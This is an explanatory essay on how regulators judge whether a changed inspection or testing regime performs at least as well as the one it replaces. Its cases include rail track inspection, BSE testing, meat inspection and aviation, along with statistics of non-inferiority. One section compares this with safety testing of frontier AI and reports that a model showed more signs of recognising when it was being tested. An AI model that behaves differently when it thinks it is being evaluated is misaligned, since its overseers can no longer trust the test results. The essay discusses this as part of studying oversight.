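# How regulators verify that a changed monitoring or testing regime performs at least as well as the one it replaced

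## What does it mean to replace a monitoring or testing regime?

In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates railway safety in the United States, allowed railways to cut visual inspections of their busier track from two a week to one. A railway that does so must run a vehicle over the same track at least once a month to measure the position and shape of the rails automatically.

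A monitoring regime is the whole arrangement for finding problems: what somebody checks, how often, where, with what instrument, and what happens after a finding. Replacing it means swapping one such arrangement, the old regime, for another, the new regime. Regulators do this in slaughterhouses, air-quality networks, cancer screening, nuclear plants and airports, and AI companies now do it with the tests they run on their own models. Each time, somebody has to judge whether the new regime protects people at least as well as the old one did. This is hard, largely because the old regime produces no more results once it has stopped.

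### The parts of a regime

The old and new railway regimes check different things. Under the old one, an inspector looks at the whole track structure, on foot or from a slow vehicle. The federal rule, in the 2026 text that CustomsMobile reproduces, lets the inspector supplement this visual check with measuring devices. The vehicles in the new regime measure track geometry, which covers the distance between the rails (the gauge), their alignment, their relative height and a few similar quantities.

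Coverage is the share of items, sites or time that a regime checks. The monthly measurement must cover all main track and sidings but may leave out crossovers, and railways must report every stretch that a vehicle or an inspector missed. Inspecting every seven days instead of every three or four reduces coverage in time, because a tie that breaks just after an inspection stays unchecked for longer.

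The instrument for inspecting railway track used to be the trained eye. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, an opinion column, describes the addition of lasers, cameras and sensors, mounted on ordinary freight trains, that take readings under the weight of a loaded train. The inspector is whoever uses the instrument and judges its output, in this case a railway employee. Federal track inspectors form a second layer, and according to their manual (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020), they visit regularly to judge how thoroughly the railway inspects itself.

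A regime also includes a threshold for what counts as a defect and a required response. A geometry reading counts as a defect when trains would have to drop at least one speed class for the track to comply with the safety standards. The railway must make the spot safe within 24 hours of confirming the reading, or immediately if the drop is two classes or more. The railways had asked for 72 hours for an ordinary defect. That would have let trains run over known defects for up to two days longer, even with the same vehicles and readings, so it makes little sense to compare two regimes by their instruments alone.

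### Four kinds of change

Most changes are of four kinds, or mixtures of them:

- Less of the same check: an inspector walks the line once a week instead of twice.
- A different instrument: a laser measures the gauge that a person used to judge by eye.
- A different choice of what to check: inspectors leave the sound lines alone and spend their time on those with a bad record.
- A different inspector: a factory's own staff take over sorting work from government inspectors.

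The kind of change determines what evidence can exist. When a regulator reduces how often a check is done, the old records can be used to approximate the new regime. A railway with ten years of twice-weekly inspection reports can remove every second report and count how many defects would have been found later, and how much later. But the records can't show how inspectors would behave under the new schedule. They may look harder if they know nobody will be back for a week, or less hard if they have twice as much track to cover.

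The old records contain no readings from a new instrument, but both instruments can inspect the same mile on the same day, and someone can measure the track directly where they disagree. A change in which items are checked is much harder to evaluate. The two regimes look at different items, so few results can be paired, and a rise in findings proves almost nothing, because inspectors on the worst lines will find more per mile whatever is happening on the lines they no longer inspect. To know, someone would have to keep inspecting a random sample of those lines. A new inspector can check the same items as the old one, but people may work differently when they know that a colleague is checking behind them, and an inspector employed by the firm he inspects may have reasons to find fewer problems.

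Real changes tend to combine these kinds, sometimes without anyone saying so. The railway case appears to combine a new instrument with less of an old check. In a letter to the agency, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) granted that automatic inspection is better at finding geometry defects, but noted that track inspectors are trained to look for 17 other kinds of problem, including broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions on the line. For all of these, the change only reduces inspection. The track workers' union claims that automatic inspection can detect only 26% of track defects, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The railways' trade association says, in the FreightWaves column, that it has in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90%. Both groups are interested parties, but both figures could be right, because the union is counting every defect on the track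 and the association only those that the vehicle measures. A regulator cannot determine from either figure whether one visual inspection a week is enough for the defects the vehicle does not measure.

It also helps to check whether the new regime has started in practice. Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August 2026, and trains derailed near the town on 11 August and 23 October. But the railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automatic inspections only to supplement them. The derailments are therefore not evidence about the effect of fewer visual inspections.

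### How well a check finds problems

Suppose a railway has 1,000 sections of track, of which 50 have a defect. Its regime checks 800 of them.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and flagged | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Checked and passed | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| Not checked | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Among the checked items, sensitivity is the share of real problems that the check detects, here 30 out of 40, or 75%, and specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, here 722 out of 760, or 95%. Even at 95% specificity, 38 of the 68 flags are false alarms, because sound sections far outnumber defective ones.

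The regime as a whole finds 30 of the 50 defects, or 60%, which is coverage times sensitivity (0.80 × 0.75). Multiplying the two works only if the checked sections are typical of the rest. If the railway had chosen 800 sections that contained 48 of the 50 defects, the same check would have found 36. A more sensitive instrument can make the regime worse if coverage falls. With sensitivity of 90% and coverage of 60%, the railway would find 27 defects instead of 30.

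Scoring both regimes this way requires a reference standard, the best available measure of which sections are truly defective. In practice a regulator can see which sections were flagged and which passed, but has to do more work to find out which are defective. Under the waiver, railway employees must measure every defect that the vehicle reports. They may first strike out obvious errors, such as the false spike in gauge that can appear at a frog, the piece of track where one rail crosses another. In the example, these measurements would show that 30 of the 68 flags were real. They would not find the 10 defects among the 732 passes, and the regulator needs those to calculate sensitivity. The Federal Railroad Administration has kept the right to run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare results, which might expose some of the missed defects, but only those that a geometry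 vehicle can measure.

A method's sensitivity also depends on the conditions in which it is used. An Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three passengers. Federal accident investigators put part of the blame on worn rail and other defects, which the railway's inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Visual inspection can therefore detect less in practice than the rule intends when an inspector has too many miles to cover.

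### Finding problems and discouraging them

Many regimes, such as tax audits and food inspections, deter problems as well as detect them, because firms that expect a check take more care beforehand. Cancer screening only detects, since the prospect of a scan does not affect a tumour.

Deterrence can fail suddenly when the chance of detection falls. Suppose a firm would save $50,000 by skipping maintenance and pay $100,000 if an inspector caught it. At the 60% chance of detection in the table, the expected penalty is $60,000, so the firm does the maintenance. If coverage slips from 80% to 60% while sensitivity stays at 75%, the chance of detection falls to 45% and the expected penalty to $45,000. A firm that cares only about money would then stop doing the maintenance. Real firms also worry about accidents and reputation, and they have to guess the odds of being caught. Still, a modest loss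 of detection can remove all of the deterrence for firms whose expected penalty was only slightly higher than their savings, and comparing two instruments on the same track would not reveal this.

Firms can also respond to a check without making anything safer. The Federal Railroad Administration explicitly forbids railways to impose a blanket speed restriction just before the measuring vehicle arrives and then lift it afterwards without making repairs. The same crooked rail no longer counts as a defect at a lower permitted speed, so the restriction would reduce the number of findings without improving the track. A fall in findings may therefore mean that the track is better, that the check has become weaker, or that the railway has learned when to expect the check.

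### Who asks and who decides

Regulated firms ask most often for a regime to be replaced, because checks cost them money and take time. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, wanted visual inspections cut to two a month. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, it argued that the inspection rules date from 1971 and that the technology now finds trouble early enough. Agencies short of staff also have reason to want a regime that needs fewer inspectors. Instrument makers stand to gain too. The railway CSX plans to use nine automatic boxcars from Ensco and a locomotive-based system from Holland. Opponents also have interests, since the union that defends visual inspection represents the people who do it. These interests are a reason to ask who produced the data, though they don't make an argument wrong.

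The Railroad Safety Board made this decision. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the Board as a group of technical experts within the agency. An advisory working group had met 11 times to discuss the results of earlier test programmes and closed without a consensus. The Board then granted part of the request as a five-year waiver. An agency can instead rewrite the rule itself, as the Federal Railroad Administration (2019) proposed to do to permit continuous testing of rails in place of a method in which the test vehicle stops to verify suspect readings.

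### Safety testing at an AI lab

An AI lab's safety testing has the same parts. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or surpass the most capable ones so far. The basic test is the capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do a particular task, often a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer network. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them. A system card is the report of test results that the developer publishes with a model.

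OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, for the cybersecurity capabilities of a model called Astra, and said that the rating required stronger safeguards. In November it rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement as well, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

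Coverage depends partly on which dangers the lab tests for and partly on when it tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists a schedule of evaluations among the shared features, for example during training, before release and after it. Testing after release matters because the system being tested can change. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, recommends new tests when a developer connects a model to web search or other software, since this may give the model new abilities.

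The AI Security Institute describes testing models with automated question sets, tasks that a model does on its own with software tools, probing by experts, and studies of whether people do a task better with the model than without it. Automated tests come first, and worrying results lead to slower ones. The sensitivity of the automated tests therefore limits the whole regime, because experts may never examine a dangerous capability that those tests miss. The Institute lists this as an open question. The studies with people come closest to a reference standard, but they are slow and expensive, and even they must use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

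An AI model's developer usually does the testing, but outsiders take part too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the Institute and by Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Unlike railway track, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which complicates the evaluation. OpenAI saw more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

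The sharpest difference from the railways is who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A railway cannot grant its own waiver, but OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework and can rewrite it. In August 2026 the company said it was doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). California and the European Union have begun to impose legal duties. OpenAI addresses those in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, with definitions of catastrophic risk that may differ from the legal ones.

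## Why can nobody observe what the old regime would have found?

When a railway cuts its track inspections from two a week to one, it can count the defects that inspectors find on a given stretch in a given month. It never learns how many they would have found on the same stretch in the same month with two inspections a week. That unknown number is the counterfactual, meaning what the old regime would have found, or prevented, had it still been running.

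Statisticians describe the difficulty with potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would have under each of two treatments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave a simple version. Let u be one site in one period, Y_new(u) its result under the new regime and Y_old(u) its result under the old one. The effect of the change on that site is

Y_new(u) − Y_old(u)

and because the site has only one regime in that period, one of the two terms is always missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. More data of the same kind do not help. A million stretches of track under the new regime supply a million values of Y_new and none of Y_old.

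Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that conditions have stayed constant. A scientist who knows a piece of laboratory equipment well may assume that it would give the same reading today as it did earlier, then apply the treatment and compare. A regulator who compares this year's findings with last year's makes the same assumption with much less justification, since track wears and restaurants change hands. The other way is to estimate an average difference across many sites, by putting some sites under each regime and subtracting one group's mean from the other's. This works only if the two groups of sites are alike. Holland warned that both solutions rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

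Inspecting the same mile of track with both methods on the same day shows how many defects each one detects, provided that the first inspection doesn't alter the track or tip off the second inspector. It can't show how many defects each regime prevents, because a maintenance crew can't spend the same year expecting both one inspection a week and two.

### The same total from different causes

The number of problems that a regime finds is a product of four factors:

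findings = items × share defective × coverage × sensitivity

As in the railway example, the checked items must be typical of the rest. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a regime is responsible for 10,000 items, of which 2% are defective. It checks half the items and detects 80% of the defects among those it checks, so it finds 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 defects. The next year, a new regime replaces it and finds 60. At least three different combinations of circumstances would produce that figure.

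| | Share defective | Coverage | Sensitivity | Findings | Share of all defects found | Old regime would have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime, year before | 2% | 50% | 80% | 80 | 40% | 80 |
| New regime, fewer defects | 1.5% | 50% | 80% | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| New regime, weaker check | 2% | 50% | 60% | 60 | 30% | 80 |
| New regime, fewer defects and more checking | 1% | 75% | 80% | 60 | 60% | 40 |

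If defects fell to 1.5%, the two regimes are equally good. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the new regime is worse, because it leaves 140 defects in place and the old one would have left 120. If defects fell to 1% and coverage rose to 75%, the new regime is better, because the old one would have found only 40. The last column shows the counterfactual, which differs in each case even though the new regime's findings are the same.

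A regulator can rule out some of these possibilities. The regime's own logs usually record coverage, so they would show whether inspectors checked 5,000 items or 7,500. If they checked 5,000, the regulator learns only that the share defective multiplied by the sensitivity is 60 ÷ 5,000, or 1.2%. A defect rate of 1.5% with a sensitivity of 80% gives that product, and so does a defect rate of 4% with a sensitivity of 30%. Counting findings more carefully can't separate the two factors. That requires outside data, for instance from examining a sample of the passed items with a reference standard. The same problem applies to the old regime's row, because a real regulator would know the 80 findings and the 5,000 checks but would have to estimate the rest.

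Chance also makes the old and new regimes harder to compare. If defects turn up independently of one another and nothing has changed, findings that average 80 a year will still drop by 20 or more from one year to the next about 6% of the time.

### Records exist only where somebody looked

In the cases so far, both the old and new regimes checked typical items. Many new regimes are meant to check different items, which makes the old records inadequate for another reason. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the courts.

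When an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the records later show whether that person came back to court. If the judge jails the defendant, the records cannot show whether that person would have come back. An algorithm proposed to make these decisions therefore cannot be scored on the defendants whom it would release but the judge jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

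One way round this problem, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100, a strict one releases 80, and the court assigns cases more or less at random. The outcomes are known for all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. The algorithm picks ten of them to jail, and the researchers count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear or committed a crime. They then compare that count with the same count for the 80 the strict judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used this kind of comparison on bail decisions and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people. They also cautioned that judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, in which case less crime would not settle whether the judge or the algorithm decides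 better.

A regulator could use contraction if inspectors are assigned similar sites but some check far more of them than others. It would apply the new selection rule to the most thorough inspector's records and see which findings the rule would still have produced. But contraction can only remove checks, so it gives no information about sites that inspector skipped, just as it gives none about defendants whom the most lenient judge jailed.

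The usual statistical correction for missing results is to reweight the results that exist. If inspectors visited one in ten small factories and every large one, an analyst can count each small factory's result ten times. This requires that every kind of site had some chance of a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because when people find it very easy to assign a case to the group whose outcomes stay hidden, no such case enters the usable records. For example, if inspectors never visit warehouses that store only sealed tins, the analyst has no results from those warehouses to reweight.

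Reweighting also fails when inspectors act on things they do not write down. An inspector may open a crate because it smells wrong. In the file that crate looks like any other, so an analyst who assumes that the unopened crates were equally bad will overestimate what a new regime would find in them. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations. Better filing would not have solved these problems, because the evaluation data come from the system that people want to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

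### Assuming the best and the worst

Even when some results are missing, the data usually rule out some answers. An analyst can find the lowest and highest possible answers, called bounds, by assuming first that all the missing results are good and then that they are all bad.

The old regime in the earlier example checked 5,000 items and found 80 problems. Suppose a proposed regime would use the same instrument to check 5,000 items chosen differently. The old regime checked 4,000 of these items and found 70 of its 80 problems among them. Nobody has ever checked the other 1,000. If all of those are sound, the new regime would have found 70 problems. If all are defective and the instrument catches every one, it would have found 1,070. Because 80 lies between these totals, regulators cannot tell from the records which regime finds more.

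An extra assumption can narrow the range, since nobody believes that every unchecked item is defective. If the old inspectors were good at picking out the worst items, the ones they left alone would yield findings at no more than the old average of 1.6%. The 1,000 unchecked items would then add at most 16 findings, giving a range of 70 to 86, which still includes 80. The choice between the regimes depends on whether the unchecked items would yield more or fewer than ten findings, and the cheapest way to learn that is to check a random sample of them.

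*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the same trade-off formally. It derives only partial answers where the decision maker may have seen more than the file records. An exact answer requires assuming that, among cases with identical records, whether someone looked was unrelated to whether there was a problem, and that every kind of case had some chance of being looked at. The warehouse and the smelly crate violate these assumptions. A regulator offered a single figure for what a new regime would have found should therefore ask which assumptions produced it. A range that doesn't rely on them may be too wide to support a decision, but it is useful to know that before the old regime stops.

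### Testing fewer cattle for BSE

The width of the bounds depends on how many of the new regime's items nobody has checked. If the new regime checks only items that the old one also checked, and uses the same test, that number is zero and no results are missing. The European Union was nearly in this position when it reduced its testing for bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle.

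From 2001, European countries tested healthy cattle over 30 months old at slaughter. They also tested at-risk cattle over 24 months old, meaning animals that had died on the farm, gone to emergency slaughter or shown signs of illness. In the 15 older member states, this came to about 10 million tests a year, while detected cases fell from 2,164 in 2001 to 149 in 2007, according to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The Commission asked EFSA what would happen if testing started at a higher age.

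A higher age limit removes some of the old tests and adds no new ones, so an analyst can work out what it would have missed in any past year by counting the positive results among animals below the proposed limit. Estimating what it would miss in future years also requires a forecast of the disease. In July 2008 EFSA estimated how many cases a year each limit would miss across the 15 countries.

| New age limit | Missed among healthy slaughtered cattle | Missed among at-risk cattle |
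|---|---|---|
| 36 months | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 48 months | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 60 months | fewer than 2 | fewer than 3 |
| 72 months | fewer than 4 | no estimate given |
| 84 months | fewer than 6 | no estimate given |

That October, officials agreed to raise the BSE testing age to 48 months for both groups from January 2009, according to All About Feed's *EU raises BSE cattle testing age* (2008).

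Andreoletti, Budka and colleagues (2009) updated the forecast the following April in *Updated risk for human and animal health*, adding Slovenia and Cyprus and drawing on more than 73 million tests, of which 5,116 were positive. They ran two scenarios. In the first, cattle born from 2004 onwards carried the disease at a constant rate. In the second, which they thought more realistic, the rate kept falling with each birth year, as it had between 1994 and 2003. Both scenarios used the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, so they tend to overestimate missed cases. Even in the first scenario, an age limit of 48 months would miss about 0.2 cases a year among healthy cattle and 0.45 among those at risk. At 60 months, the figures rise to 1.6 and 2.5.

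Few cases are at stake because the infected animals were old. BSE spread through feed containing animal protein. The EU banned such protein completely in farm animal feed in 2001, and most of the remaining cases were cattle born before the ban. Their average age at detection rose from 7 years in 2001 to nearly 12 in 2008, and few were close to 48 months old.

### What the cattle records leave out

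The forecast is good evidence of how many cases the old tests would have caught and the new ones would not, but not of how many cattle were infected. In one experiment that Andreoletti and colleagues cite, the test could detect the disease only after 97% of the incubation period had passed. Neither regime could detect infection in animals slaughtered before that point, so those animals could not count as missed.

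The forecast also depends on the pattern of infection staying the same. The ages of the cases reflected past infection, mostly from before the ban. If contaminated feed reached calves again, the new cases would be younger, and more of them would fall below the age limit for testing. EFSA thought that testing at-risk cattle from 48 months would still detect most cases in a resurgence, but testing from 24 months would be more sensitive. The 2009 estimates assumed that the feed ban and the removal of the riskiest organs at slaughter would continue.

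Farmers might also change when they send animals to slaughter. Under the old limit, a farmer with a sickly animal of 47 months gained nothing by sending it before it reached 48 months. Under the new one, he might avoid a test by doing so. Records from before the change cannot show this behaviour, because farmers did not yet have a reason for it. Routine results after the change would not expose the forecast's error either, because the animals whose results could contradict it are no longer routinely tested.

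Old records can show what a reduced testing regime would have found only if they include the information the new regime uses to select animals. The World Organisation for Animal Health now recommends testing only cattle with clinical signs that fit BSE. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*, took the 55 cases that the EU and Britain had found since 2015 and asked experts to judge from the clinical notes whether each animal would have qualified for a test. The experts agreed that 3 would have and 28 would not, but could not agree on the other 24. The recommended regime would therefore have selected between 5% and 49% of the known cases. The clinical notes were too sparse to narrow that range, and the more reliable signs often appear only when an experienced vet provokes them, so they could not be checked after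 the animals had died. The 2008 question could be answered fairly precisely because the records gave a year of birth for nearly every case.

The same gap affects the forecast. For 2025 to 2029, Nielsen and colleagues expect the present European regime to detect about 20 cases, nearly all of them atypical BSE, rarer forms that occur mainly in old cattle and may arise spontaneously. They expect the recommended regime to detect between 1 and 9. They also considered a compromise that adds routine testing of cattle found dead above 60 or 72 months. Existing records do contain an animal's age and whether it died on the farm, so they could estimate the compromise's effect, and they expect it to keep detection close to the present level.

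## What does "at least as well" mean, and who has to prove it?

A regulator who says a new regime performs at least as well as the old one may mean that it loses nothing, or that it loses too little to matter. When European officials raised the age for BSE testing to 48 months, for example, they accepted that the new regime might miss an occasional case the old one would have caught. The legal phrases that require equal protection don't specify which meaning applies, and they differ on what to compare and who must supply the evidence.

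### Four legal standards

American states may run their own inspection of meat sold within the state. The statute, *Federal and State cooperation* in the U.S. Code, requires a state's law to impose inspection and sanitation requirements "at least equal to" the federal ones. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the federal meat inspectorate, also looks at how the state applies its rules. FSIS's *“At Least Equal To” Guideline for State Meat and Poultry Inspection Programs* (2016) defines the phrase as "not less effective" than the federal standards, and lets states use different methods. The state bears the burden of proof and must submit a documented self-assessment by 1 November each year, which FSIS checks on site at least once every three years. If a state fails and doesn't correct the problem, federal inspection replaces its own.

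The same standard applies to laboratory tests. Under FSIS's *“At Least Equal To” Compliance Guideline for State Meat and Poultry Inspection*, states should use methods that detect the same pathogens as the federal methods, and should supply experimental evidence validating them. They should not retest a contaminated product in the hope of a clean result. The guideline doesn't specify how many contaminated samples a state's method may miss that the federal method would detect.

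In American aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a design that does not meet a rule as written by finding that it provides an "equivalent level of safety." According to the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the agency makes this finding when literal compliance cannot be shown but compensating factors provide the same level of safety. The FAA compares the design with the level of safety the regulation intended and does not need to compare it with an older aircraft. It then publishes its technical reasons in a memorandum, which also records the features that must stay in place for the aircraft to remain airworthy.

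Rules in related fields specify who has to prove equivalence. *Approval for deviation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer who wants to depart from a performance standard for an aircraft part to show what compensates for the departure. For space launches, the Code's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) requires the applicant to demonstrate equivalence "clearly and convincingly", and allows no substitute for certain core safety criteria.

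French law requires a new or modified transport system to be at least as safe overall as what exists. This principle is called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) in older documents and GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*) in current ones. *Décret 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022), on local passenger lines, compares a line's overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties with the existing level or with that of lines providing comparable services. For the wider railway system, the safety authority EPSF describes the principle as no regression. EPSF's *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021 fixant les objectifs, les méthodes, les indicateurs* (2022) extends it to operation and maintenance, so it presumably covers changes to how a railway inspects its track.

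French operators can prove equivalence by following recognised technical standards, by comparing their system with an existing one, or by analysing the risks explicitly. For metros and trams, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, sets conditions for the comparison. The existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect, because matching an unsafe system is not enough. The project's promoter makes the case, an approved outside body assesses it, and the state decides. For automated road vehicles, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) allows a dedicated safety study where no comparable system exists. The choice of comparator also matters in AI, where the European code of practice uses the phrase "similarly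 safe or safer".

The standard for American rail waivers is the loosest of the four. A waiver must be "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", which doesn't mention the old regime. The Federal Railroad Administration has long read the phrase as referring to the safety of operations, workers and the public, according to Safety+Health's *Railroad safety agency aims to clarify regulatory relief process*. In October 2024 the agency proposed to define both halves of the phrase. Its press release, *FRA Proposes Rule Clarifying the Need to Demonstrate Highest Safety Standards* (2024), said that whoever asks for relief must demonstrate safety. The agency withdrew the proposal as of 31 December. The track-inspection waiver of December 2025 had to meet the existing standard, whose wording didn't require the railways to show that they would find as many defects as before.

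| Standard | New arrangement's comparator | Who supplies the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least equal to" (state meat inspection) | The current federal programme | The state, every year | FSIS |
| "Equivalent level of safety" (aircraft) | The safety that the rule intended | The manufacturer | FAA |
| "Globally at least equivalent" (French transport) | The existing system, or a comparable one | The promoter or operator | The state, often after an outside assessment |
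| "Consistent with railroad safety" (US rail waivers) | None stated | The railway that asks | Federal Railroad Administration |

### Detection, condition and harm

"Better" can refer to the number of problems a regime detects, the condition of the thing it monitors, or the harm to people. A regime can be better by one of these measures and worse by another. Suppose a stretch of railway has 100 geometry defects and 100 other defects, such as broken ties. The old regime finds 60 of each kind, while the new one finds 90 of the geometry defects but only 40 of the others. Suppose also that one in 1,000 undetected geometry defects causes a derailment, as does one in 200 of the other undetected defects. The new regime then finds more defects in total (130 rather than 120), but the expected number of derailments rises from 0.24 to 0.31.

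| | Old regime | New regime |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 120 | 130 |
| Defects left in the track | 80 | 70 |
| Expected derailments | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The new regime detects more defects and leaves fewer behind, but it raises the expected number of derailments by almost 30% because it misses more of the dangerous ones.

The number of problems found can also be a poor measure of actual conditions, because a stricter regime can deter neglect and leave inspectors with fewer problems to find. In cancer screening, detecting more tumours is not a gain in itself, since some of them would never have made the patient ill. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are found between two rounds of screening.

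The French and aviation standards are about safety, and so about harm. But accidents are rare, so the evidence applicants can gather quickly is nearly always about detection. An applicant who shows that a new instrument finds more defects still has to explain why that should mean fewer injuries, and that explanation is often the weakest part of the case. FSIS uses a mixture of evidence: it reviews a state's laws, staffing and laboratories, and before a site visit it also asks for a year of pathogen findings and product recalls.

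### Trading one danger against another

In the hypothetical railway, the new regime detects 30 geometry defects that the old one missed, but misses 20 that the old one detected. Under the rule for state meat inspection, missing those 20 could be enough for the application to fail. FSIS judges nine components separately, including civil rights and financial accountability, and a state that falls short on any one of them is not "at least equal", however well it does on the rest.

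When an aircraft design doesn't literally meet a certification rule, the applicant has to compensate with other factors. Those factors must restore the safety that particular rule was meant to provide, so a quieter cabin can't make up for a weaker wing.

The French guide for metros and trams takes a middle position. A promoter may make up for a weakness in one piece of equipment with a better device elsewhere or with extra maintenance. But a lower risk of individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot offset a higher risk of collective ones, such as derailments and fires. STRMTG justifies this by the severity of collective accidents and the public's particular aversion to them. The guide also bars promoters from claiming credit for travellers who switch from cars to trams. Those travellers may well be safer, but counting them would let each new tram system be less safe than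 the last.

Regulators have a reason to allow offsetting, because almost every change makes something slightly worse. A regulator who forbids any loss of protection against any danger will keep old regimes that kill more people than their replacements would. But offsetting requires weights for the different dangers, and the party that wants the change often supplies them. In the railway example, the new regime is safer only if an undetected defect of the other kind is less than 1.5 times as dangerous as an undetected geometry defect. I assumed it was five times as dangerous. If nobody knows the ratio, the regulator can't tell from the total number of defects found which regime is safer, and does better to set a separate requirement for each serious kind of defect.

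### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

Suppose the regulator has settled on detection of one kind of defect. Let d be the new regime's sensitivity minus the old one's. A study gives an estimate of d and a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Statisticians distinguish three claims:

- Superiority: the new regime is better. The whole interval lies above zero.
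- Equivalence: the two differ by less than a stated amount in either direction. The whole interval lies between minus that amount and plus that amount.
- Non-inferiority: the new regime is not worse by more than a stated amount, the margin. The whole interval lies above minus the margin.

The margin is the largest loss of performance that still counts as "at least as well". Non-inferiority usually fits a change of regime best, since nobody objects if the new regime is much better.

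Applicants sometimes report "no significant difference" instead. That means only that the confidence interval includes zero, which is easy to achieve with a small study. The following invented results use a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Known defects per regime | Old regime finds | New regime finds | Interval for d, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 82% | −21.5 to +5.5 | No significant difference, but non-inferiority not shown |
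| 800 | 90% | 89% | −4.0 to +2.0 | Non-inferior, and equivalent |
| 5,000 | 90% | 88.5% | −2.7 to −0.3 | Significantly worse, but non-inferior |
| 800 | 90% | 94% | +1.3 to +6.7 | Superior |

The smallest study found no significant difference, but its data are also consistent with a loss of 21 points. The study with 5,000 defects showed that the new regime is worse, but by less than the margin.

The choice of test also determines who has the burden of proof. An ordinary significance test assumes that the regimes are equal, so a weak study favours whoever wants the change. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new regime is worse by at least the margin, and a weak study leaves that assumption in place. A law that puts the burden on the applicant is much weaker if the regulator accepts "no significant difference" as proof.

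### How many known defects a comparison needs

When each regime examines a separate set of defects, the number required in each set is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the sensitivities the planners expect from the old and new regimes. The 1.96 gives a 2.5% chance of passing a new regime whose sensitivity is lower by exactly the margin, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of passing one that is truly as good as the old. If both regimes detect 90% of defects, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A margin of 10 points then requires about 190 known defects per regime, and halving the margin to 5 points roughly quadruples that number, to about 757.

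Most inspected items are sound, so collecting 757 defects requires a much larger sample. If 5% of track sections are defective, about 15,000 sections must be examined, and someone must establish the true condition of each with a reference standard. The regulator also needs a limit on false alarms, because a regime that flagged every section would pass any test of sensitivity.

The formula assumes that the new regime loses no sensitivity. If its true sensitivity is 88%, it will pass a study with 757 defects per regime slightly less than half the time, even though a loss of 2 points is well within the margin. For it to pass 90% of the time, the study would need about 2,280 defects per regime.

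A margin of 1 point would require about 18,900 defects per regime, and a margin of zero would require infinitely many. An applicant can therefore show statistically that a new regime is "at least equal", read literally, only by proving that it is better. A regulator who accepts less than that is using a margin, even if it is unwritten.

### Choosing the margin

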